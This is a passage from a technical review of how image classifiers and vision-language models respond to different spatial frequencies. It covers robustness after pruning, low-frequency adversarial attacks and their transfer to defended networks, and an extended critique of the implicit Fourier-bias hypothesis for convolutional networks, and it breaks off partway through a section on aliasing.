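| Pruning method | Low band | High band | Accuracy, unperturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | 9.45 | 3.80 | 93.64 |
| Hessian-Aware Pruning | 10.45 | 3.52 | 95.76 |
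| AdaSAP | 12.46 | 15.29 | 89.62 |
| Ueno and colleagues' method | 1.94 | 0.13 | 96.12 |

Hessian-Aware Pruning is the most informative case because it barely changed accuracy on unperturbed images but increased errors under low-frequency waves by a tenth. Measuring only accuracy on unperturbed images would have missed this loss of robustness. AdaSAP's figures are harder to interpret because that network also became 6.5 points less accurate on unperturbed images.

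The larger relative increases in the low band don't necessarily mean more additional mistakes there. If the dense network's error were 10% at a low frequency and 60% at a high one, one extra percentage point would be an increase of 10% at the low frequency but only 1.7% at the high one. The boundary between the bands is also uncertain. The stated definition puts 145 of the 1,024 frequencies, or 14%, in the low band, but the overall averages that Ueno and colleagues report fit a low band containing about 22% of them.

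### Band-limited noise and multimodal models

For vision-language models, recent studies have mostly used noise from a narrow band of frequencies instead of exact waves. Some of the test images come from research on human eyesight. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) fed such noise and small striped patches to the image encoders of 45 models. For each pattern, they measured the angle between the encoder's output and its output for a plain gray image. DINOv2 responded most at middle frequencies, roughly as people do, but OpenCLIP and SAM-2 responded very unevenly from one frequency to the next. However, a change in an encoder's output does not always change the answer of a model built on it.

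In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured the models' answers instead. They showed the models similar noise images at 160 contrast levels and asked whether there was a pattern, wording the question in 25 ways. Sensitivity at a frequency is 1 divided by the contrast at which the model answers "yes" half the time, so a contrast of 0.02 gives a sensitivity of 50.

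They then added noise to photographs from ten ImageNet classes, keeping its root-mean-square size the same in every band. For InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies to which the models had been most sensitive. Removing a band, with the same root-mean-square change to the photographs, produced a similar pattern but lowered accuracy less than adding noise did.

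This suggests that an attacker could find a model's weak frequencies just by asking it questions. But the two models belong to one family, and Hernández-Cámara and colleagues chose them because their sensitivity had a clear peak. For some other models, the measured sensitivity depended strongly on the wording of the question. The noise they call adversarial was random, so the test measures average damage rather than the worst an attacker could do within a band.

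## Attacks restricted to low frequencies

An attacker can search a frequency band for the most damaging perturbation instead of adding random noise to it. Researchers have mostly tried this with the lowest frequencies, which hold most of a photograph's content and which blurring and compression leave nearly unchanged.

### Confining a perturbation to a few coefficients

These attacks usually apply the discrete cosine transform to the whole image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, define it for an N-by-N channel as

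V[j,k] = cⱼcₖ Σ x[m,n] · cos(π(m + ½)j/N) · cos(π(n + ½)k/N)

where c is √(1/N) for index 0 and √(2/N) for every other index. With these factors the transform preserves lengths, like the unitary Fourier transform. Its coefficients are real, so they have no conjugate partners, and the low frequencies all lie in one corner of the grid. A wave with index j completes j/2 cycles across the image.

The attack has three steps:

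1. Choose a ratio r and keep only the coefficients whose indices are both below rN.
2. Fill these coefficients and set the rest to zero. An attacker who knows the gradient uses its cosine coefficients, and one who doesn't draws random numbers.
3. Transform the result back to pixels, scale it to the budget and add it to the image.

Iterative attacks repeat the last two steps. If the attacker keeps one eighth of the frequencies per axis on a 224-by-224 image, 28 × 28 = 784 coefficients remain in each channel. That makes 2,352 across all three channels, or 1/64 of the full image's 150,528. The highest-frequency wave that remains along either axis completes 13.5 cycles across the image, compared with 111.5 for the highest on the full grid. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also searches 2,352 coefficients, and *GSBAᴷ*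 (2025) keeps a quarter of the frequencies per axis, which gives 9,408.

The four-pixel gradient (1, 4, 1, 0) from the Fourier-ℓ∞ example has cosine coefficients 3, 1.47, −2 and −1.69. Keeping the first two and transforming back gives (2.46, 1.90, 1.10, 0.54), a gentle slope. Its length is 3.34, compared with 4.24 for the full gradient. Against a linear classifier, an attacker confined to these two frequencies therefore needs a perturbation 1.27 times as long as an unrestricted attacker does to have the same effect.

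Guo and colleagues measured the same effect using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The table shows their mean squared errors converted to root-mean-square changes in brightness levels out of 255.

| Frequencies kept per axis | Dimensions | Root-mean-square change | Success rate |
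|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 2.1 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

The attack still succeeded on every image when restricted to one eighth of the frequencies, and the average change was only about two brightness levels. This refutes the claim that adversarial examples must be high-frequency.

The increase from 1.3 to 2.1 levels also roughly indicates which frequencies the network is sensitive to. If the network were linear near each image, the retained 1.6% of the coefficients would hold about 40% of the gradient's power. A random 1.6% would hold about 1.6% of the power, so the attacker would need a perturbation eight times as long as the unrestricted one.

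### Savings in queries

Restricting attacks to low frequencies is most useful in the black-box setting, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs and must find a good direction by trial and error. Guo and colleagues modified two black-box attacks to use this restriction.

The boundary attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image with so much noise that the model misclassifies it, then repeatedly takes a random step and moves a little closer to the original, keeping the new image only if the model still gets it wrong. Guo and colleagues drew the random steps from low frequencies and used a tuning algorithm to choose r for each image, from 1/4 down to 1/32. They counted an attack as successful if the root-mean-square change fell below about eight brightness levels within 30,000 queries. The median number of queries in successful attacks fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

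The low-frequency version also used larger steps and made one query per iteration instead of the original's two, which accounts for part of this saving. The median number of iterations fell from about 2,010 to 1,128.

The second attack, based on natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient by adding many random noise patterns to the image and comparing the losses. The goal was to make the model predict a randomly chosen class while changing each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Restricting the noise to low frequencies cut the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444 and raised the success rate within 100,000 queries from 94.7% to 98.6%. This comparison is cleaner than the first because only the noise changed. But the attack kept the lower half of the frequencies along each axis, so its noise was only loosely low-frequency.

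A smaller search space doesn't save queries by itself. In D dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√D along the gradient. In a band of k dimensions that holds a share s of the gradient's power, the component is about √(s/k). If s is 0.4 and k is D/64, each step makes about five times as much progress as in the full space. For a random set of coefficients, s would be about 1/64 and the gain would disappear, although the search space would be equally small. **The savings depend on how much of the gradient lies in the band, relative to the band's size.**

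Low-frequency steps also helped against defenses that clean up an image before classifying it. Another version of the paper compares the boundary attacks after 4,000 iterations, including a pixel attack with steps as large as those of the low-frequency attack. The table gives the remaining root-mean-square change in brightness levels, so a lower number means a more successful attack. Total variation minimization smooths an image by reducing differences between neighboring pixels.

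| Defense | Pixel noise, small steps | Pixel noise, large steps | Low-frequency noise, large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| JPEG compression | 35.1 | 23.2 | 7.5 |
| Reduction to 3 bits per color value | 35.8 | 23.6 | 8.1 |
| Total variation minimization | 14.9 | 13.6 | 5.9 |

Step size can't explain the low-frequency attack's advantage, because large steps did slightly worse than small ones on the undefended network when the noise covered all frequencies. JPEG compression and bit reduction often erase small pixel changes, so the label stays the same and the attacker learns nothing from the query. Smooth changes survive this processing better. The results against defenses therefore depend on what the preprocessing removes as well as on the network's sensitivity.

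Guo and colleagues also used the low-frequency attack to change the top label that Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, gave to a picture of a dog. The pixel version of the attack failed to do this within 8,000 queries. This demonstration used a single image, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

### Low frequencies or just fewer dimensions

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether an attack's success depends on which frequencies it uses. They restricted a standard gradient attack to the same number of lowest-frequency, middle-frequency, highest-frequency or randomly chosen cosine coefficients, and ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels. Attacks meant to cause any error took one or ten steps and could change each pixel by up to 16/255. Attacks meant to produce a chosen label took ten steps and could change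 each pixel by up to 32/255.

The low-frequency version did better than the other three restricted versions, so its success didn't come just from having fewer dimensions. It did worse than the unrestricted attack on NASNet, an undefended network, when the attacker had NASNet's gradients. On an adversarially trained network, it did better than the unrestricted attack with one step and when aiming for a chosen label, but not when the attacker had ten steps to cause any error.

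In principle, restricting the perturbation can't help an attacker who knows the network. Every low-frequency perturbation within the pixel budget is also available to the unrestricted attack, so the restricted attack can do better only if the unrestricted search is too short or gets stuck. The restriction can help when the perturbation is transferred to another network, because the best perturbation for one network need not be the best for another.

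Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on one network or a group of three and tested them on other networks. The targets included the four best defenses from a 2017 competition, each of which processes the image before passing it to the adversarially trained network. The table gives success rates in percent for ten steps at 16/255, first for unrestricted perturbations and then for those limited to the lowest 128 frequencies per axis.

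| Perturbation computed on | NASNet (undefended) | Adversarially trained network | Four competition defenses, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 30 → 27 | 9 → 18 | 10 → 18 |
| Three undefended networks | 70 → 65 | 18 → 46 | 21 → 45 |
| One adversarially trained network | 8 → 39 | 8 → 37 | 7 → 36 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 19 → 62 | 13 → 60 | 13 → 57 |

The restriction slightly reduced transfer between undefended networks. It raised the success rate for every other combination of networks, often several times over. This includes transfer from adversarially trained networks to undefended NASNet, so the benefit isn't limited to defended targets. Attacks aimed at a chosen label still transferred poorly to defended networks, even with the restriction.

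Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defenses reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies. The competition's winning defense, a trained denoiser, added no protection against low-frequency perturbations to the network behind it. This agrees with the heat maps, in which adversarial training lowered errors at high frequencies but not at the lowest ones. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether robustness at low frequencies is inherently hard to achieve or whether the attacks used in training rarely produced low-frequency perturbations.

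Two details limit the conclusion. The defenses were weak by later standards, since the unrestricted attack consistently succeeded within ten steps when given the adversarially trained network's gradients. The "low" frequencies, the lowest 128 of 299, also include waves with up to 63.5 cycles across the image, well into the range that other researchers call middle.

### A different result on CIFAR-10

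On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. Sharma and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and ten steps against an adversarially trained network that already misclassified 12.9% of unperturbed images. The success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 frequencies per axis to 46.4% with 16 and 26.5% with four. The success rate of perturbations computed on a separate adversarially trained network fell from 38.1% to 20.0%. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network succeeded only about 14% of the time, with or without the restriction.

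Sharma and colleagues think that CIFAR-10's small images lack the rich range of frequencies found in ImageNet photographs. One eighth of the frequencies per axis allows 13.5 cycles on a 224-pixel ImageNet image but only 1.5 on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. However, the training also differed, because the CIFAR-10 network learned from perturbations computed against itself, while the ImageNet network learned partly from perturbations computed on other networks. Separating the two explanations would require training both networks in the same way.

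### Transfer in newer attacks

In more recent studies, lower frequencies are not always better for attacks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* restricted a gradient attack on vision-language models to one frequency band at a time. The low-frequency attack changed 95.5% of predictions, but the high-frequency and unrestricted attacks were also highly effective.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, instead computed ordinary attacks and then filtered the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary convolutional networks classified none of the attacked images correctly, but removing enough high frequencies raised accuracy to about 40%. The lowest frequencies of the attacked images did almost no harm by themselves. This shows that an unrestricted attack makes its effective changes outside the lowest frequencies.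 A search confined to low frequencies might still succeed, as it did for Guo and colleagues.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent transfer results for smooth perturbations. The attack alters an image generator's compressed code for a picture, and its decoder turns these alterations into mostly low-frequency changes. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled four vision transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best competing attack. Against five defenses, the average was 70.8%, compared with 47.9%. On the other convolutional networks, a competing attack did slightly better.

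Perturbation size may explain part of this advantage. The attack penalized changes above its nominal limit of 16 brightness levels per pixel but didn't forbid them. The reported image quality implies a typical root-mean-square change of about 20 levels, which is impossible within that limit. Extra smoothing of the code lowered the average success rate from 98.2% to 89.9%, but it also reduced the typical change from about 26 levels to 20, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency either.

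*TESSER* (2025) also links smoother perturbations to better transfer. Its smoothing step reduced the high-frequency share of perturbations computed on vision transformers from 52–55% to 45–47%.

High frequencies can also help an attack. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) added noise to an image's high frequencies while choosing which internal features to attack. The resulting perturbations fooled seven other models more often, and the benefit grew as the noise covered more of the spectrum. However, the noise affected only the choice of features, and the final perturbation could use any frequency.

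Attacking in the frequency domain doesn't guarantee better transfer. In experiments by Kouni and colleagues, a Fourier-based attack with a pixel budget transferred between ordinary ImageNet networks 32.8% of the time, slightly less often than AutoAttack.

### Visibility

Using the same pixel limit for all attacks may unfairly favor low-frequency ones, because people notice smooth patches of color more easily than fine noise. Sharma and colleagues found that at a limit of 16/255, perturbations restricted to the lowest 128 frequencies or fewer were visible while unrestricted ones were not, though the pictured objects remained easy to recognize.

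Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether individual images were original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of unperturbed images to be original, but only 19.0% of those from the latent attack. For two pixel-based attacks, the figures were 19.2% and 11.5%, so the latent attack's smooth perturbations weren't clearly easier to spot, even though they could exceed the pixel limit. With eight participants and 50 images per attack, the study is too small to settle the question.

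The objection about visibility applies mainly to comparisons at large pixel budgets, because visibility matters less for the smallest perturbations. Guo and colleagues' gradient attack at r = 1/8 changed pixels by only about two levels on average, while Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16. Limiting the perturbation at each frequency according to its visibility, as Deng and Karam did for universal perturbations, would make comparisons at large budgets fairer.

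### Low frequencies and sparsity

The theory of linear convolutional networks predicts reliance on few frequencies, which may be high or low. Low-frequency attacks don't test this directly. Suppose two linear classifiers have end-to-end weight vectors of equal length, confined to the same 784 low-frequency waves. One puts all its weight on a single wave, and the other spreads it evenly over all 784. An ℓ2 attack restricted to this band changes both outputs by the same amount, the perturbation's length times the weight vector's length. If the attacker may use only one wave, the effect on the first classifier stays the same, but the effect on the second falls to 1/28 of its previous size.

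Cosine coefficients aren't ideal for such a test. A cosine pattern that varies in both directions is a sum of two crossing waves. A pattern with an odd index completes a fractional number of cycles, which spreads it over many Fourier coefficients. A classifier could therefore rely on a single cosine pattern without being sparse in the Fourier basis.

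## Whether the bias survives nonlinear layers and small filters

To test fairly whether practical networks rely on few frequencies, researchers need to compare networks that learn from the same images and differ only in how their layers connect. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained such a set on CIFAR-10. They later extended the comparison to five datasets in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024).

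They were testing what they call the implicit Fourier regularization hypothesis, which has three parts:

1. Full-width convolution makes training favor few frequencies even when the network has ReLU layers.
2. Small filters shift the learned weights toward high frequencies, because a filter that covers only a few pixels can't also keep to a narrow band of frequencies.
3. Attacks use the frequencies that the network has learned, so small-kernel networks have high-frequency adversarial perturbations.

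The first part extends the linear theory to nonlinear networks. The second part goes beyond the theory, in which the training data determine whether the favored frequencies are high or low.

### The networks and the measurements

The set contained fully connected, full-width, small-kernel and locally connected networks. A locally connected layer covers the same small patches as a small-kernel layer but learns a separate filter for every position. Networks of each kind had one or three hidden layers, with either ReLU or no nonlinear function.

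For the linear networks, Ortega Caro and colleagues wrote each layer as a matrix and multiplied the matrices to get the end-to-end weights. For the ReLU networks, they used the input gradient instead. They then attacked every test image, using 1,000 gradient steps and a pixel limit of 8/255, and averaged the Fourier spectra of the perturbations. The attacks succeeded on every image for all four kinds of network, but the frequencies they used depended on the architecture.

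### Sparse weights with full-width filters only

The table gives the Fourier-ℓ1 norms for the linear networks. The fourth column is the squared ratio of the weights' Fourier-ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm. This equals the number of equally strong Fourier coefficients that would have the same ratio.

| Linear network | Hidden layers | Fourier-ℓ1 norm of weights | Equivalent number of equal coefficients | Fourier-ℓ1 norm of attacks |
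|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width | 1 | 1,598 | 9 | 376 |
| Full-width | 3 | 1,418 | 7 | 265 |
| Fully connected | 1 | 2,232 | 17 | 506 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 2,168 | 15 | 504 |
| Small-kernel | 1 | 2,623 | 27 | 556 |
| Small-kernel | 3 | 2,392 | 23 | 550 |

The equivalent numbers look low for spectra with at least 1,024 coefficients, so they are more reliable as a ranking than as literal counts of waves. In that ranking, full-width networks clearly have sparser weights than fully connected ones, as the theory predicts, and small-kernel networks have the least sparse weights of all. Extra depth lowers the full-width norm by 11% and the fully connected norm by only 3%, which also fits the theory.

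The Fourier-ℓ1 norm sets how much a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack can change a linear network's output, so such an attack could change the one-layer small-kernel network's output 64% more than the full-width network's. This doesn't establish which network is more robust, because robustness also depends on the margins, and Ortega Caro and colleagues didn't run attacks bounded by a Fourier norm.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these networks either. They classified only 35% to 41% of test images correctly, and a linear classifier of 3,072 pixel values is very unlikely to classify all 50,000 training images correctly. If the data aren't separable, the training loss normally has one best linear classifier, which all of these architectures can represent and should approach given enough time. The differences in the table therefore probably reflect how far training had progressed at each frequency, not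 the limit the theorem describes.

For the ReLU networks, Ortega Caro and colleagues report the norms of the attacks.

| ReLU network | Fourier-ℓ1 norm of attacks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width | 405 | 52% |
| Fully connected | 534 | 52% |
| Locally connected | 588 | 54% |
| Small-kernel | 665 | 63% |

In the caption to these norms, they write that both full-width and small-kernel convolutional networks produce attacks with smaller norms than fully connected networks do. The numbers support this only for full-width networks, since the norm was 665 for small-kernel networks and 534 for fully connected ones. Three standard convolutional networks with small filters, including ResNet-18 and VGG-19, also had norms well above 534. Dividing by the length of the perturbations doesn't change the order of the four networks in the table.

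Convolutional ReLU networks with full-width filters had the same accuracy as fully connected ReLU networks, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. It suggests that the bias toward few frequencies persists with ReLU activations. But the prediction that convolutional networks rely on fewer frequencies than fully connected ones fails for the small filters used in practice.

### From weights to attacks

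The third part of the hypothesis has moderate support. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared the spectrum of each network's weights with that of the attacks on it. The rank correlation was 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for ReLU networks.

They had expected a perfect match for linear networks, and suggest that the match is imperfect because an attack may need only some of a network's features. The ℓ∞ limit on pixel changes is a simpler explanation. The worst perturbation of a two-class linear network is proportional to the weights under an ℓ2 limit, but keeps only their signs under an ℓ∞ limit. For example, four weights of (1, 4, 1, 0) have Fourier amplitudes of 3, 2, 1 and 2. Their signs, (1, 1, 1, 0), have amplitudes of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The spectra of the weights and the perturbation would therefore differ even if the attack used every feature.

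*Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* tests the same link by training two masks for each CIFAR-10 image. The first removes as many frequencies as possible while a ResNet-20 still classifies the image correctly. The second, trained on the attacked image, preserves the wrong label. The average cosine similarity between the two masks was just under 0.5 for all three attacks tested, with large differences between images. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave correlations of about 0.6 or more. So attacks on a small-kernel ReLU network tend to use frequencies that the network needs. The masks are weak evidence about whether the network itself is sparse, because training penalized masks that kept many frequencies.

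### Hidden shortcuts

Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested the bias by adding a class-specific pattern to the images. For each class, they drew a random number for every Fourier coefficient, kept a random 20% or 10% of these numbers, and added the result to the spectrum of every training and test image in that class. A network can use this pattern to classify an image without recognizing the object. A network that favors sparse weights in the Fourier domain should learn this shortcut more easily. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

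| Network | No shortcut | 20% of coefficients | 10% of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 48.5 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
| Full-width, linear | 41.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Full-width, ReLU | 52.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 |
| Small-kernel, linear | 41.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| Small-kernel, ReLU | 56.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |

Going from 20% to 10% of the coefficients halves the shortcut's power. The fully connected and small-kernel networks became less accurate, but the full-width networks gained eight to nine points, with or without ReLU. A network that minimizes the Fourier-ℓ1 norm benefits mainly from the strongest coefficients, so it should lose little when the pattern gets sparser. The gain may come from less overlap, since the patterns for different classes share fewer frequencies at 10%. **This is the best evidence in the study that the linear theory's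 bias survives ReLU.**

The second experiment used a shortcut in a ring of low, middle or high frequencies, with strengths of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005 respectively, because photographs naturally have weaker content at higher frequencies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the transform is unitary, the high-frequency shortcut changes a typical pixel by at most about a twentieth of a brightness level, which an ordinary image file would round away. These results are for linear networks.

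| Linear network | Hidden layers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width | 1 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Full-width | 3 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected | 1 | 99.8 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 100.0 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Small-kernel | 1 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Small-kernel | 3 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

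Accuracy without a shortcut was about 40% to 42%, so the full-width networks barely used the middle- and high-frequency shortcuts. With the high-frequency shortcut, the three-layer small-kernel network reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for the three-layer fully connected network.

### Why the least sparse networks find the shortcuts

In the first experiment, small-kernel networks did much better than full-width networks, although their weights were the least sparse. If sparse weights helped a network find a sparse shortcut, the full-width networks should have done best. The shortcut's strength relative to the photographs can explain this result. The shortcut was equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs are weak at high ones, so it stood out most at high frequencies. A network could find it by amplifying all high frequencies, without singling out any particular one.

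Small filters need very few weights to amplify high frequencies more than low ones. On a row of 32 pixels, the filter −1, 2, −1 multiplies frequency 2 by 0.15 and frequency 14 by 3.8, a ratio of about 25. Applying the filter three times raises the ratio to about 16,000. This would explain why depth helped the small-kernel networks so much, since the high-frequency shortcut was 1,000 times weaker than the low-frequency one.

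Full-width filters could produce the same amplification, but training has to learn it separately for each frequency, and does so much more slowly for faint ones, as in the two-pixel example. In a small filter, all frequencies depend on the same few weights. If the filter learns to amplify edges because that helps the network classify the photographs, it also amplifies every faint high-frequency pattern.

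On this account, the shortcut experiments with small filters measure how fast a network learns faint signals, not how sparse its solution is. This fits the finding by Ortega Caro and colleagues that adversarial perturbations of a ResNet-18 moved from low to high frequencies as it trained. Architectures that learn at different speeds may therefore show different spectra after the same number of epochs. Rescaling the images so that all frequencies have equal average power would help settle the matter, because the advantage of small filters should then shrink if it comes from amplification.

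### The role of weight sharing

Locally connected networks use small patches, as small-kernel convolutions do, but don't share weights across positions. With three layers, the locally connected network reached 54.7% with the high-frequency shortcut, far below the small-kernel network's 98.5%. Its weights also had less power at high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency bias requires weight sharing as well as small patches.

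The 2024 version reports the same pattern using the half-power frequency, below which half of a spectrum's total power lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this frequency was higher for small-kernel networks than for full-width ones, and it also differed between small-kernel and locally connected networks. The pattern was different on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have little useful high-frequency content. Caro and colleagues write that locally connected networks gained about 13% on average from middle- and high-frequency shortcuts, but the accuracies in their table show an average gain of 6.7 percentage points. Small-kernel networks gained about 32 points from the same shortcuts, so the locally connected control supports their conclusion more strongly than the text suggests.

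In the first version, the linear locally connected network was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 35% compared with 41%, which could have weakened the control. Caro and colleagues later retrained the one-layer networks, and the supplement to the 2024 version lists accuracies of 40.7% and 40.2%. Low accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

Learning speed is harder to rule out. Every position in the image contributes to the gradient of a shared filter, whereas a locally connected filter learns from only one. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated the effect exactly for nonlinear networks that learn to imitate a convolutional one. When the values at different positions are uncorrelated, the convolutional network follows the same learning path as the locally connected one, but P times faster, where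 P is the number of positions.

Correlation between positions weakens this advantage. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, the locally connected network learned faster at the same learning rate. When Mori and Weber tuned each network's learning rate to the length of training, the locally connected network was ahead early in training and the convolutional network was ahead later. Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and the theory assumes few positions with many features each, so it can't predict the size of the effect on CIFAR-10. It does show that networks with the same patches can differ only in learning speed. The locally connected control therefore suggests that weight sharing contributes to the bias, but doesn't establish that weight sharing inherently favors high frequencies.

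### The uncertainty principle

Ortega Caro and colleagues use the Fourier uncertainty principle to explain the second part of their hypothesis. A signal that is nonzero on only a few pixels can't have all its power in a narrow band of frequencies. They infer that smaller filters have more power at high frequencies.

The principle is correct, but it applies to high bands as much as to low ones. If frequencies 0 to 7 and their conjugate partners count as low in a row of 32 pixels, the low band contains 15 of the 32 coefficients. The share of a filter's power that can fall in this band depends on how many weights the filter has.

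| Weights in the filter | Smallest possible low-frequency share | Largest possible low-frequency share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 15% | 79% |
| 3 | 4% | 93% |
| 32 (full-width) | 0% | 100% |

The three-pixel average has 91% of its power in the low band. The filter −1, 2, −1 is just as small and has only 6% there. Shrinking the filter narrows the range from both ends, so a small filter can be neither purely low-frequency nor purely high-frequency. **Small filters permit a preference for high frequencies but don't require one.**

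Training might still favor high frequencies. In the 2024 version of their paper, Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on grayscale CIFAR-10 images with filters from 3 by 3 up to the full 32 by 32. As the filters grew, the end-to-end weights had a smaller share of their power at high frequencies, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. This is good evidence that filter size matters on CIFAR-10, but the linear theory suggests a reason other than a preference for high frequencies. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks, shrinking the filters moves the favored norm from Fourier-ℓ1 toward ℓ2, which spreads the weights over more frequencies. If the data are concentrated at low frequencies, as photographs are, the additional frequencies are higher ones.

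A theorem by Yun and colleagues gives the solution for any filter size when a two-layer network is trained on one example. With two weights, the filter becomes (1, 1) if neighboring pixels are mostly alike and (1, −1) if they mostly have opposite signs. For the smooth signal (1, 4, 1, 0), the share of the end-to-end weights' power at the mean is 100% with a full-width filter, 82% with two weights and 50% with one, so a smaller filter leaves more power at higher frequencies. But for (1, −4, 1, 0), the same percentages apply to the fastest wave, so shrinking the filter moves power toward lower frequencies.

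### The proof

The second signal contradicts Ortega Caro and colleagues' theorem that concentrating each filter on fewer pixels increases the share of high frequencies in the end-to-end weights. The 2024 version of the paper rewords the theorem in terms of filter size but keeps the same proof, which has gaps at several steps.

The proof begins with a single filter. The uncertainty principle gives a minimum for the sum of the filter's share outside a small region of pixels and its share outside the low band. The proof reduces the first share and concludes that the second must increase, but that follows only if the sum is already at its minimum. For example, if the minimum is 0.5 and the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, the first can fall to zero while the second stays at 0.6.

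The next step combines the layers by assuming that the combined filter's low-frequency share is at most the product of the layers' separate shares, which isn't true in general. The three-pixel average has 91% of its power in the low band, so under this assumption two in a row would have at most 83%. They have 99%, because each layer removes some of the high frequencies that the previous one let through. The mistake is to use an upper bound on the combined filter's low-frequency power without accounting for its total power, which may also be smaller than the product of the layers' powers.

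Even a valid upper bound on a share wouldn't show how the share itself changes. The bound could fall from 90% to 80% while the share rises from 40% to 50%. The product in the proof also includes only the convolutional layers. The final fully connected layer has a weight for every position and can strengthen or weaken any frequency that the earlier layers haven't completely removed.

A separate lemma shows that using smaller filters never reduces the squared weights needed to represent a linear classifier, and may increase them. The lemma is correct, but it applies to low-frequency classifiers as well as high-frequency ones. Predicting a shift toward high frequencies would require proving that the squared weights increase more for low-frequency classifiers. The experiments therefore support the second part of the hypothesis for photographs, but the theorem doesn't explain their results.

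### Theory of nonlinear convolutional networks

In the linear theory, each layer multiplies each frequency by its own factor, and the product of these factors describes the whole network. This no longer holds when the network includes ReLU. According to *DC is all you need* (2024), ReLU keeps the frequencies of its input and adds higher ones, as well as a constant whose size depends on the input's frequencies. Clipping does the same to a wave added to a black background. A later layer can therefore detect a high-frequency wave from the average brightness of its input alone, whatever the wave's phase.

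Some consequences of the linear theory still seem to hold. Jagadeesan and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With 3-by-3 filters, the sum of the squared weights was about 4.95 whether the network had one, two, four or eight channels, as their linear theorem would predict. The sum fell from about 10.6 with one-pixel filters to 3.9 with 8-by-8 filters. These results support using the linear theory as a guide to ReLU networks on a simple task, but the experiment measured the total size of the weights, not their frequencies.

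Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from a batch of images, can change the bias even without ReLU. *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in two-layer linear convolutional networks with a single filter, batch normalization leads training toward equal margins across image patches. ResNets normally use batch normalization, so the Fourier-ℓ1 result might not describe them even if they were linear and had full-width filters.

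More recent theory of ReLU networks has focused on patches instead of frequencies. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, start from the fact that gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the curvature of the training loss is at most 2/η in every direction. They prove that in a two-layer network with small receptive fields, this limit acts as a penalty on the weights that is large for filters that respond to many of the patches in the training images and small for those that respond to few.

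Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with a separate filter at each position, so this penalty doesn't require weight sharing. Their theorems concern accuracy on new images, not the frequencies of weights or attacks, and therefore don't contradict the locally connected control. But they do show that small patches can affect what a nonlinear network learns without favoring particular waves. Any such preference would have to come from the patches themselves, and so from the training images.

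## How downsampling folds frequencies together

Practical networks also differ from the linear theory because they shrink their feature maps, the grids of values passed from one layer to the next. They do this by striding or pooling, which can cause aliasing.

### From eight samples to four

Take a row of eight samples and the wave of frequency k, whose value at position n is e^(2πikn/8). A stride of 2 keeps only the even positions. With n = 2m, the values that remain are

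e^(2πik·2m/8) = e^(2πikm/4)

For frequency k + 4, the four remaining values are e^(2πikm/4) · e^(2πim), and the last factor is 1 for every whole number m. Frequencies k and k + 4 therefore leave the same four values. The table shows this for real waves that start at a crest.

| Cycles | Eight samples | Samples kept |
|---|---|---|
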